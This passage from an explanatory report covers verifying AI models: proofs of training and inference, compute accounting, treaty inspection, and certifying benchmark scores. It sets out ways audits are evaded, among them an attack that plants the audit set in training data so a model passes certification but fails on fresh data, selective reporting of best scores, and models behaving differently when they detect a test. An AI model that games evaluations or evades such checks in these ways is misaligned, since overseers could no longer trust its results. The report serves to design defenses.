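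An audit function can connect the two commitments by running FlashProve's commitment procedure on the weights under ZKAudit's commitment and returning the result. If the result matches the value that customers hold, both commitments contain the same weights. This would be slow for a large model, because the developer would have to prove every calculation in a procedure that already takes 39 minutes for Maverick.

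A verifier can compare the weights more quickly if both systems represent them as a formula, as the sumcheck protocol does. In the earlier example, the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 gave a formula whose value at the point (4, 6) was 83. After the developer has published both commitments, the verifier picks a random point and asks for each formula's value there. If the point is (4, 6) and both values are 83, the numbers behind the two formulas are almost certainly the same, because different formulas rarely agree at a random point. This check requires both systems to calculate in the same finite field, and many don't.

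An auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights can compute both commitments and sign a statement that they match. This requires a trusted party again, but only for one brief task.

A combined audit also has the weaknesses of both systems. Razzaq explains that FlashProve is expected to resist quantum computers because it uses hash functions. The commitments that ZKAudit mainly uses lack this resistance, so a future forger with a quantum computer could attack the training proof without having to break FlashProve.

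#### Several models under one name

Customers request a model by name, but a developer may use one name for several sets of weights. It may update the model every few weeks, run a smaller version at busy times, or test two candidate versions on different customers.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching signed claims about a model's training and release to the hash of the exact file instead of its name, so that no one can pass off one file's claims as another's. A company that wants to use the model would run a program that checks the claims and then admits, quarantines or blocks the file. The proposal is a four-page position paper and has not yet been tested by Tan and colleagues. The training and test proofs would still be needed, because a signature doesn't prove that a claim is true.

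For a hosted model, the developer could keep a public register of every commitment it serves under a name, with the dates each was in use. Each receipt would state which commitment produced the answer. A developer that wanted to keep the specific commitment secret could instead prove in zero knowledge that the answer came from one of those on the register.

Every entry in the register needs its own proofs. Otherwise, the developer could list a model with an excellent score beside one that had never taken the test, then send nearly all traffic to the untested model. In April 2025, such a register would have listed two commitments under the name Llama 4 Maverick, with the rating of 1417 beside the version that Meta had not released.

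## Using the audit between rivals, regulators and states

A customer who catches a supplier swapping models can cancel the contract. When the parties are rival companies or states, the cheater has more to gain, and the verifier often wants to steal the secrets it is checking. An audit between rivals therefore has to deter cheating while revealing little about those secrets.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrows a simple test from earlier research on "covert" adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to go unnoticed. A check deters them when:

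```
chance of detection × cost of being caught  >  gain from cheating
```

Suppose a developer falsely claims that it never trained on a rival's outputs, and the undeclared data fill one of the 18 segments of its training run. In this invented example, the lie brings in $50 million of extra sales, and exposure would cost $200 million in damages and lost contracts. The check therefore deters the developer if the chance of detection is above 25%. Retraining 4 of the 18 segments at random, as in the GPT-2 example, gives a 22% chance and an expected loss of $44 million, so lying is still profitable. Retraining a fifth segment raises the chance to 28% and the expected loss to $56 million, so the developer does better by telling the truth.

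A bigger penalty can make up for a weaker check. If exposure cost a billion dollars, any chance of detection above 5% would be enough to deter cheating. But this only works on a party with a lot to lose. A start-up that will go bankrupt without the contract may not care how big the fine is, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage from cheating might accept almost any penalty.

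Cankaya expects a system between states to screen millions of computations a day. If it screened five million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise five false alarms every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheating state pass off real violations as errors. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like. They would also agree on a procedure, which has yet to be written, for the prover to disclose progressively more information until both sides can agree whether an alarm was caused by error or malice.

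### Undeclared models

The proofs described so far cover only models that the developer has declared. That is enough for most customers, who care only about the model they are using. A rival, however, worries about models the developer has not declared. Shavit admits in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a company could publish hashes of all its declared training transcripts and still have trained other models in secret.

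A proof about one file can't show that no other file exists. But training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and somebody has to make those chips, sell them and plug them in. Shavit's 2023 framework therefore tries to account for the chips:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the necessary kind.
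2. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip saves a hash of the model weights in its memory.
3. For every hash, the owner has to supply a training transcript that explains it. The transcript itself can stay hashed until both sides check it on a cluster of computers that they trust.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check that the owner still has each chip, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its hashes match the ones the owner reported.

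An undeclared run would leave hashes that don't match any declared transcript. Inspectors could detect the run from any one of the chips involved, so the owner would have to keep all of them away from inspectors to hide it.

Shavit works out how many inspectors this would take. Suppose there are ten million AI chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, and somebody secretly uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 30 days. This occupies about 1,270 chips, of which roughly 1,210 will have saved at least one hash. If inspectors check 19,000 randomly chosen chips that month, then:

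```
P(caught) = 1 − (1 − 1,210 / 10,000,000)^19,000 ≈ 90%
```

Over a year that comes to about 232,000 chips. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, checking them all would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls as the secret run gets larger, so the framework suits a limit on very large runs. But it reliably catches only runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash saved before the run passed the limit isn't evidence of a violation. It would easily miss a small fine-tuning run, or training on the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already bought by 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features. Some newer chips would need an exemption, since Shavit knew of no simple way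 to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate.

### Reporting how companies use their compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that each company regularly report what it uses its computing power for and that outside auditors check the reports. Companies could start doing this with the chips they already have.

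The reports are meant to support "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule depends on compute accounting, even if the rule never mentions compute, because a company can break nearly any rule on machines the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore have to check that the machines they know about are doing what the company says, and that there aren't any others.

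*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its use of compute. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the time, the type of chip, the person responsible and the model or data involved. It then sorts the jobs into categories, adds up the hours and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, the company spends 64% of its compute on making its models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on research that doesn't improve capabilities. It also publishes descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from that last category, so that outsiders can judge whether they belong there.

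Classifying the jobs is harder than counting the hours. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. Research on supervising a model, for instance, may also make the model better at coding. They worry most about companies misclassifying such work or using somebody else's computers for it, because companies can do both without lying outright. They don't think the basic version of their scheme would work in a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to game it. They argue that much stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

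Even a 6% error could matter. In a blog summary, Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most AI research) by a year. If the 6% error is a share of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%.

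The proofs from earlier sections could back up individual entries in the log. If a company says that it used some of its machines overnight to answer customers with a particular model, it could prove that a random sample of those answers came from that model. But the proofs can't show that the log is complete. For that, auditors would have to compare it with purchase records, electricity bills and the machines on site.

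### A waiting period before internal use

AI companies can use a new model internally, including for AI research, before any customer sees it. An audit of the public service would miss this use. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes requiring developers to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing.

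The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait, since blocking training would give developers a reason to hand over fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, such as a patched model needed to counter one already doing damage.

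Ten days is short by the standard of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. That is four weeks, about as long as the evaluation group METR had with GPT-5 before its release.

The filed hash prevents the developer from presenting last night's checkpoint as one that has completed the waiting period. It doesn't show that anybody tested the checkpoint, or that the developer's internal tools use only checkpoints that have completed the period. An auditor could check which checkpoints the tools use by rerunning a sample of their answers, but would still need compute accounting to rule out hidden machines. Lifland also points out that the developer might get around the rule by doing its research with a publicly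 available model, its own or a competitor's. A copy compressed to four bits has a different hash, so the rule has to specify whether the copy needs a new waiting period.

Supporters of pacing disagree about whether to delay models (a lag) or limit research compute (a cap). *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, but favors combining them, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. The lags it considers last months, because during a lag a company would have to do its AI research with older models.

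### What the law requires

The law requires much less than any of this. As of December 2026, the three laws that matter most for claims about training data and models all rely on developers to describe their own work.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template covers types of data, large public datasets and the main websites scraped, but it doesn't require a list of documents. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine began in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor whether companies have met this duty, but not assess their training data work by work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*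 (Andrš, 2026) explains that keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily avoid the Act.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets online. They must list the sources or owners, the approximate number of items and the collection period, and state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The law doesn't require anyone to audit the summary before the developer posts it.

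The state's other law, SB 53, took effect on the same day but deals with catastrophic risks, not training data. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the thinking behind the law: companies understand the technology best, so they choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it. In November California was still working out how to implement this.

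SB 53 also prohibits certain false statements about risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. In the invented example above, lying brought in $50 million, so a single maximum fine wouldn't deter the developer even if the state was certain to catch it. Nearly all the deterrence would have to come from lost business. Dean and Larsen would start by putting compute reports in the SB 53 framework but want to move them into financial disclosures or some other channel with real liability as soon as possible.

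Lawmakers could make the data summaries more useful, with little added burden, by requiring a Merkle root with each one. The public would learn nothing extra, but an investigator with a court order could later demand the data used to compute the root, and the developer couldn't alter the list beforehand without being detected.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the further concern that AI systems are changing faster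 than the methods for evaluating them.

### Agreements between states

Before a state agrees to significant concessions, it needs better evidence from the other state than a regulator needs from a company. A company that lies to a regulator may end up in court, but no comparable authority can punish a state that lies to another state.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to continue talks on AI safety and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. These first steps need little verification, but a limit on training would be much harder to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI want the US and China to lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. Verification is a key part of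 their plan because they assume that the members won't trust one another.

States have previously given up on limits they couldn't check. According to an article in War on the Rocks, nuclear negotiators failed to agree on a complete test ban, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspections.

In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, compared what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

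| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues based their "yes" for data centres on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They also assumed that it might have to cover secret military uses. One of their schemes requires special verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential computations.

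Shih, Song and colleagues are more guarded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026. They treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. They also want both countries to be able to trust the verification research itself.

#### Who builds the equipment

If American engineers build the verification devices, China will suspect a hidden back door, and the United States will suspect the same of Chinese devices. Shavit hoped that open designs for security chips would help, since anyone could examine them. Cankaya doubts that two rival states can ever trust the same chip if it has any complexity. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts to find and would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear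 arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's solution is for each side to bring its own computer:

1. Network taps in the data centre hash the traffic between machines. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover enters the underlying data into a sealed environment on its own premises. It contains one computer that the prover trusts and one that the verifier trusts.
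3. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and decides whether it broke the rules.
4. A verdict leaves the environment only if both computers agree.

Both sides still have to trust a few parts, but these are simple enough to inspect. One is an optical splitter, made of fused glass fibres, which copies the light in a cable so that the prover can see everything the verifier's computer sends out. The prover also retransmits each message through its own equipment to remove any secrets hidden in the timing, and a second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the content is unchanged.

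The audit could still leak a little information, because the verifier's computer could disagree on purpose and the verifier would learn one bit, a yes or a no, from each blocked verdict. The two sides would therefore need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before somebody investigates.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for an unbuilt design, and Cankaya invites specialists to find mistakes in the draft.

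### Inference only, or training as well

A treaty would be easier to verify if monitored data centres could only run approved models. Inspectors could then check each answer by rerunning it with the committed weights, or ask for a proof. The tools for this are far ahead of those for verifying training. Nobody can yet prove a full training run of a large model, and reinforcement learning has no good protocol. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen to run approved models.

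The objection is that inference can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a task, and a computer that checks only those attempts would classify them as ordinary inference. A data centre could also run an approved model all day, pass every check, and send the answers to a hidden site as training data for a new model. Another reason to focus on training, according to Shavit, is that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it without leaving a trace and run it on consumer hardware.

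Cankaya wants to cover both training and inference, but considers the hardest case to be a state using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The weights would still match the commitment, so the verifier would have to know what each computation was for. Cankaya argues that a system capable of that would also detect secret training, whereas totals such as the share of compute used for training would reveal very little.

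Checking inference seems a sensible place to start for a temporary pause, provided inspectors can account for chips outside the monitored sites. It would not be enough for a lasting agreement, because most countries will want to train some models, if only for medicine or safety research, and their rivals will want to know what those models are.

### Cryptography or inspectors

Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive because the two sides don't have to agree on anyone to trust. China could check a proof from an American company on a Chinese computer, with software written in China, and learn nothing about the weights. An inspector, by contrast, might take a bribe or be a spy. Governments that know this restrict what inspectors may see, and Shavit notes that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

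Inspectors have the advantage of being available now. Under the START treaties, Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random in return for the same right. Inspectors can also notice things that nobody thought to ask about. A proof covers only a claim specified in advance, so it remains valid even if there is a second row of machines behind a locked door, whereas an inspector can ask what is behind the door. The IAEA also keeps some of its detection methods secret, so a cheat can't prepare for all of them, while a prover has to know exactly what a cryptographic protocol will check.

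The two also depend on each other more than their supporters sometimes suggest. A hash of network traffic is worthless if someone runs an extra cable around the tap, and Cankaya expects that people or cameras will have to guard the equipment for the foreseeable future. Cryptography can limit what those guards need to know. They have to check that the cables follow the plan, but they never have to see the data.

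Companies in the same country have an easier problem than rival states, because they can usually find an auditor both sides accept and a court that will punish a leak. For them, commitments and a few dollars' worth of inference proofs are already a useful addition to an ordinary audit. Rival states have no such court, so until training proofs work at full scale, they will have to count chips, guard buildings and rerun samples on two sets of computers.

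## Certifying a test result

To certify a test score, a developer has to prove a statement in which every part is fixed, such as this one:

```
weights     the ones under commitment C
settings    this system prompt, no randomness, one attempt per question
test        the file of 500 questions with hash T
scoring     the program with hash G
result      412 correct
```

The developer commits to the weights, and the test's owner publishes the two hashes. The developer then runs the test, proves each answer, and publishes the total with a proof that the scoring program produced it. Leaving out any line gives the developer a way to improve the result. Without the settings, for instance, it could attempt each question ten times and count only the best attempt.

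Scoring a multiple-choice test only requires comparing letters. In a coding test, the scoring program has to run the code the model wrote. If another AI model marks the answers, its weights and instructions are part of the scoring program too.

### Proving each answer

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, published the first general design for this. Earlier systems suited particular kinds of model, while theirs accepts any model saved in ONNX, a standard file format. It works in four steps:

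1. The software converts the model into a list of arithmetic operations for the proof to cover. It also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and saves the questions and answers.
3. It proves each answer separately. Every proof includes the hash of the weights.
4. It bundles the proofs into an attestation. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask for a proof with the same hash.

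The simplest bundle includes every answer, so anyone can calculate the overall score and other scores. For example, an outsider could find out that a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy does much worse on some groups of people. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copycat model, so South and colleagues describe an extra proof that reveals only the total. A developer that chooses this option should also prove a total for each group, because nobody else can calculate those totals.

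The design was general, but the models were tiny:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple digit recogniser | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |

Each nanoGPT output is one token, so an answer of 100 tokens would take 77 hours to prove on one machine, although several machines could share the work. FlashProve now takes about nine seconds to prove 1,024 tokens from a model more than a million times larger.

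A test also has many questions, which can reduce the proving time per question. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves only a sample of the arithmetic and handles models with up to 70 billion weights. Its proving time depends mostly on the weights and hardly at all on the amount of text, so one proof can cover many questions in little more time than it would take to cover one. For TinyLlama, a small language model, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time from 94.8 to 99 seconds.

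### Keeping the test secret as well

A developer that proves its own answers has to see the questions, so the owner can't safely use them again. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, avoid this by running the test in a trusted execution environment, where the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights:

1. The environment starts up from published software, creates an encryption key and provides an attestation that covers both.
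2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the questions and scoring program, all encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
3. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model's code or the auditor's from tampering with anything else.
4. It posts the total in a public log, signed together with the hashes of the model, questions and scoring program.
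5. Customers later use the model in a similar environment, which refuses to load weights that don't match the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics chips. They tested the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, each compressed to four bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

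| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the protected environment costs about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip, since protection itself only roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on graphics chips that support protected computing.

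Cryptographic proofs have since become cheaper than this prototype. At $3 an hour for an H100, FlashProve can prove 100,000 tokens for a much larger model at a cost of about 76 cents. The hardware's remaining advantage is that it keeps the test secret.

Because of that secrecy, customers see only a hash of the questions and have to trust the auditor that the test is any good. To avoid depending on one hardware maker, in this case Amazon, the parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each verifier decide which result to believe. But the weights and questions would then be in more places, and a break-in at any one of them would expose both.

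### A certified model that fails in use

South and colleagues warned that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, serve exactly that model, and pass every check. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) developed such an attack in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference.

Suppose that an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims, and saves money whenever it denies one. An auditor requires 95% accuracy on 1,000 past claims, but lets the insurer see those claims beforehand. The insurer could then cheat as follows:

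1. It puts the audit claims in its training data, with the correct answers.
2. Around each one it adds slightly altered copies, all with the answer "deny".
3. It trains the model honestly on these data and proves that it did.

For a claim described by two numbers, the training data would look like this:

```
age    amount    answer
 41    $2,300    approve    (the audit claim)
 42    $2,300    deny
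 40    $2,300    deny
 41    $2,301    deny
 41    $2,299    deny
```

The model is a decision tree, which sorts claims using a series of questions such as "is the amount above $2,000?" Training continues until every final group contains only one kind of answer, so the tree has to separate the audit claim from its four neighbours. Luck and colleagues prove that the finished tree gets every audit claim right, but approves other claims only if they are almost identical to one in the audit.

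Luck and colleagues tried versions of the attack on six standard datasets, including census and credit records. In one experiment, a model that would be certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit set scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same population. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, but this model did worse because they had reversed the answers in the rest of its training data to make it as wrong as possible outside the audit. A real insurer would prefer the version of the attack that denies claims. In that experiment, the share of denials looked normal on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh data.

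The insurer can still pass if the auditor makes it prove that its training data resemble the audit set, by adding more copies of the audit claims until the averages match. Standard tests of averages and spread never flagged the forged data in the experiments.

The attack is weaker on neural networks, which include language models. On employment records, a neural network averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data. Luck and colleagues didn't try the attack on a language model. But language models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified without anyone designing the data for that purpose, so a developer could probably make a model memorise a test on purpose.

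#### Why the proofs were valid

Every proof in this attack is true. The insurer did train the model correctly on the data it committed to, and the model does answer the 1,000 audit claims correctly. The auditor, however, wanted to know about the next claim, which neither proof covers:

```
what the proof shows       the model passes on this audit set
what the auditor wants     the model would very probably pass
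                           on a new random set of claims
```

A model's results on a random sample are usually a good guide to its results on the whole population, but only if the model is independent of the sample. If the insurer builds the model around the 1,000 claims, it no longer matters how many there are or how the auditor chose them. Better cryptography can't fix this, because the insurer cheats when it chooses the training data, before any proof begins.

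Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers either don't specify when the developer sees the audit set or suggest using a public one. The cryptography isn't broken, but it certifies less than a reader might assume.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a secure certificate. Three of its requirements are familiar: a good model should pass, the developer can't change the model after committing to it, and the auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the result. The new soundness requirement is that the auditor must reject, with high probability, any committed model that falls short of the required property on the whole distribution by more than a small margin, however the developer made the model.

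Their protocol meets this definition by putting three steps in the right order:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws *n* items independently at random from the distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on those items.

Liang and colleagues use the same order in zkLLMPoT. It works with any suitable commitment and proof system, so designers could fix several vulnerable schemes without new cryptography.

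The auditor also needs a margin, since a good model can have bad luck with the sample. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate and δ the margin. The auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most *t* + δ, and the bound that ZKAudit uses to choose its sample sizes then gives:

```
P(a model with true error of at most t fails)      ≤  2e^(−2nδ²)
P(a model with true error above t + 2δ passes)     ≤  2e^(−2nδ²)
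```

With a limit of 5%, a margin of two percentage points and 10,000 items, a model passes if it gets at most 7% of the items wrong, and a pass certifies a true error of at most 9%. The probability of failing a model whose true error is within the 5% limit is below 1 in 1,000, as is the probability of passing one whose true error is above 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. At FlashProve's speed, proving 10,000 answers, each up to 1,024 tokens including the question, would take one H100 about 26 hours and cost about $78. Collecting 10,000 good questions would probably cost far more.

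Drawing fresh test items isn't enough to certify every property of a model. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, usually by adding random noise during training. A developer can weaken this protection for one person by including several copies of that person's record, and still prove that it added the prescribed noise. Fresh test items don't help here because the fault is in the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the developer could prove there were no duplicates, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

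### Drawing the questions

The auditor has to draw the items after the commitment, but that isn't enough if the developer knows the pool they come from. If an auditor picks 1,000 questions at random from a public collection of 10,000, the developer can prepare for all 10,000. Some of the attacks had an effect even with knowledge of only a small part of the audit set.

An auditor who already has a secret test can publish the test's hash before the developer commits to the weights. The developer still can't prepare for the questions, and the hash shows that the auditor didn't choose them to help or harm a particular company.

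Luck and colleagues list three ways to keep later audits fair once a developer has seen the questions: regularly collecting new questions, using cryptography that hides the questions even during the audit, or continuously checking answers to customers' real requests. Protected hardware can also hide the questions. Even when the questions are hidden, the auditor should limit attempts, because a developer that submits hundreds of slightly different models can keep whichever changes raise the score.

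The test items should also represent the tasks that matter to whoever relies on the score. Suppose a model solves 90% of a fresh, random sample of Python bugs, and a company buys it to fix bugs that are half in Python and half in Java. If it solves 60% of the Java bugs, the company will see a success rate of 75%, even though the certificate is correct. The items should also look like ordinary work, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

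### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose that a committed model answers 900 of 1,000 fresh items correctly. The usual 95% interval is:

```
standard error  =  √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000)  =  0.0095
interval        =  0.9 ± 1.96 × 0.0095   =  88.1% to 91.9%
```

If auditors repeated this procedure many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The interval of roughly 88% to 92% applies only to the distribution that the items came from. The protocol uses a more cautious bound, which gives 85.7% to 94.3% for the same result.

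Both calculations assume the items are independent. But questions often come in groups, such as ten about each of 100 documents, and one misreading of a document may make all ten answers wrong. If answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, which widens the interval to roughly 86% to 94%.

A certificate should therefore include the score, its confidence interval, the number of questions and how the auditor sampled them. A buyer comparing two models also needs to know that a one-point gap on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance, at least when each model answers different questions. For two models scoring near 90%, the gap would have to be about 2.6 points to be statistically significant.

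### Publishing only the best score

Even a developer that follows all these rules could test 20 models and publish only the best score. Suppose each model would get 90% of all possible questions right and is tested on its own set of 1,000 fresh questions. By luck alone, the best score will be about 91.8% on average. The 95% interval around that score runs from 90.1% to 93.5%, which doesn't include the true 90%.

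A developer can also test a single model several times and publish only the highest score. In experiments by Schnabl and colleagues, the same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU in three runs, mainly because its output was partly random. The developer could also try several system prompts, or take ten different tests and report only three.

Registering every attempt would expose this. The report's sources offer no finished system of this kind, but one could work like this:

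1. Before the questions are released, the developer registers the commitment, the settings, the test it will take and the number of runs.
2. The test's owner gives the questions only to registered entrants, all at the same time. Otherwise a developer could enter one model, keep the questions and privately try them on the rest.
3. Every entry gets a public result by a deadline. If the developer withdraws or fails to supply a proof, the register shows that too.
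4. Anyone who publishes a score has to give the number of attempts beside it.

Readers can then correct for the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, a simple method is to replace the 95% intervals with 99.75% intervals, which are about one and a half times as wide. The best score of 91.8% then has an interval of 89.2% to 94.4%, which includes the true value. The developer could also retest the winner once on new questions. The second score plays no part in choosing the winner, so luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

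*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes part of such a register for tests in which AI models score one another's answers. The judge commits to a score before learning which model wrote the answer, and then reveals the score. If it matches the commitment, it is stored permanently on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This prevents a judge from changing its score to favour a particular model, but the record can't include trial runs that a developer carried out elsewhere.

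The public log in Attestable Audits has a similar gap if a developer can stop a run before the result appears. The environment could close this gap by logging the start of every run, so that an abandoned run would leave an entry without a score. A developer might still enter models under several company names, so whoever keeps the register has to check which developer each entry belongs to.

Developers don't have to register the private tests they run while building a model. A developer may compare a thousand versions on its own questions and enter only the best one, because that choice doesn't depend on the fresh items in the certified test.

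## What real-world evaluations must still check

Suppose a developer's audit proves that the declared data produced the committed weights, that customers get their answers from those weights, and that the weights were scored on fresh questions. Using fresh questions rules out the trick that let one model score over 99% in its audit but under 30% outside it. A hospital that wants to use the model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine must still check the surrounding software that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also can't show whether somebody planted something in the training data, or how well the model will sort real patients' letters when the hospital is busy.

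### The configuration around the weights

People attach safety findings to a model's name, but the name of a hosted model leads to whatever configuration the provider is running at that moment. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define what an auditor needs instead. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that somebody reaches by using the name *i* in circumstances *c*, such as a particular day, country and account. Then:

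```
name i is stable over C   if   r(i; c) is the same configuration
                               for every c in C
```

*C* is the range of circumstances that a claim is meant to cover. A name can be stable for an afternoon but not for a year, so an auditor who tests a model in June and wants the finding to hold in December needs the name to stay stable for six months. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "unbound" if the name isn't stable over the claim's range. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell later which system that was. Ristea and Mavroudis count only material differences between configurations, so somebody still has to decide whether, for example, a new type of chip is material.

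In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed an update that had given too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. A more serious case followed in late December, when reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. A public register of commitments would have helped in both cases if the weights had changed, but not if xAI had only changed a filter.

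#### OpenAI's fingerprint codes

Some providers offer information about the configuration themselves. One of OpenAI's interfaces returns a short code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer, and OpenAI describes the code as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. In each measurement they sent the same prompt to one model name 100 times, with randomness turned off and a fixed seed, always from the same American account. They collected 11,600 codes for each name:

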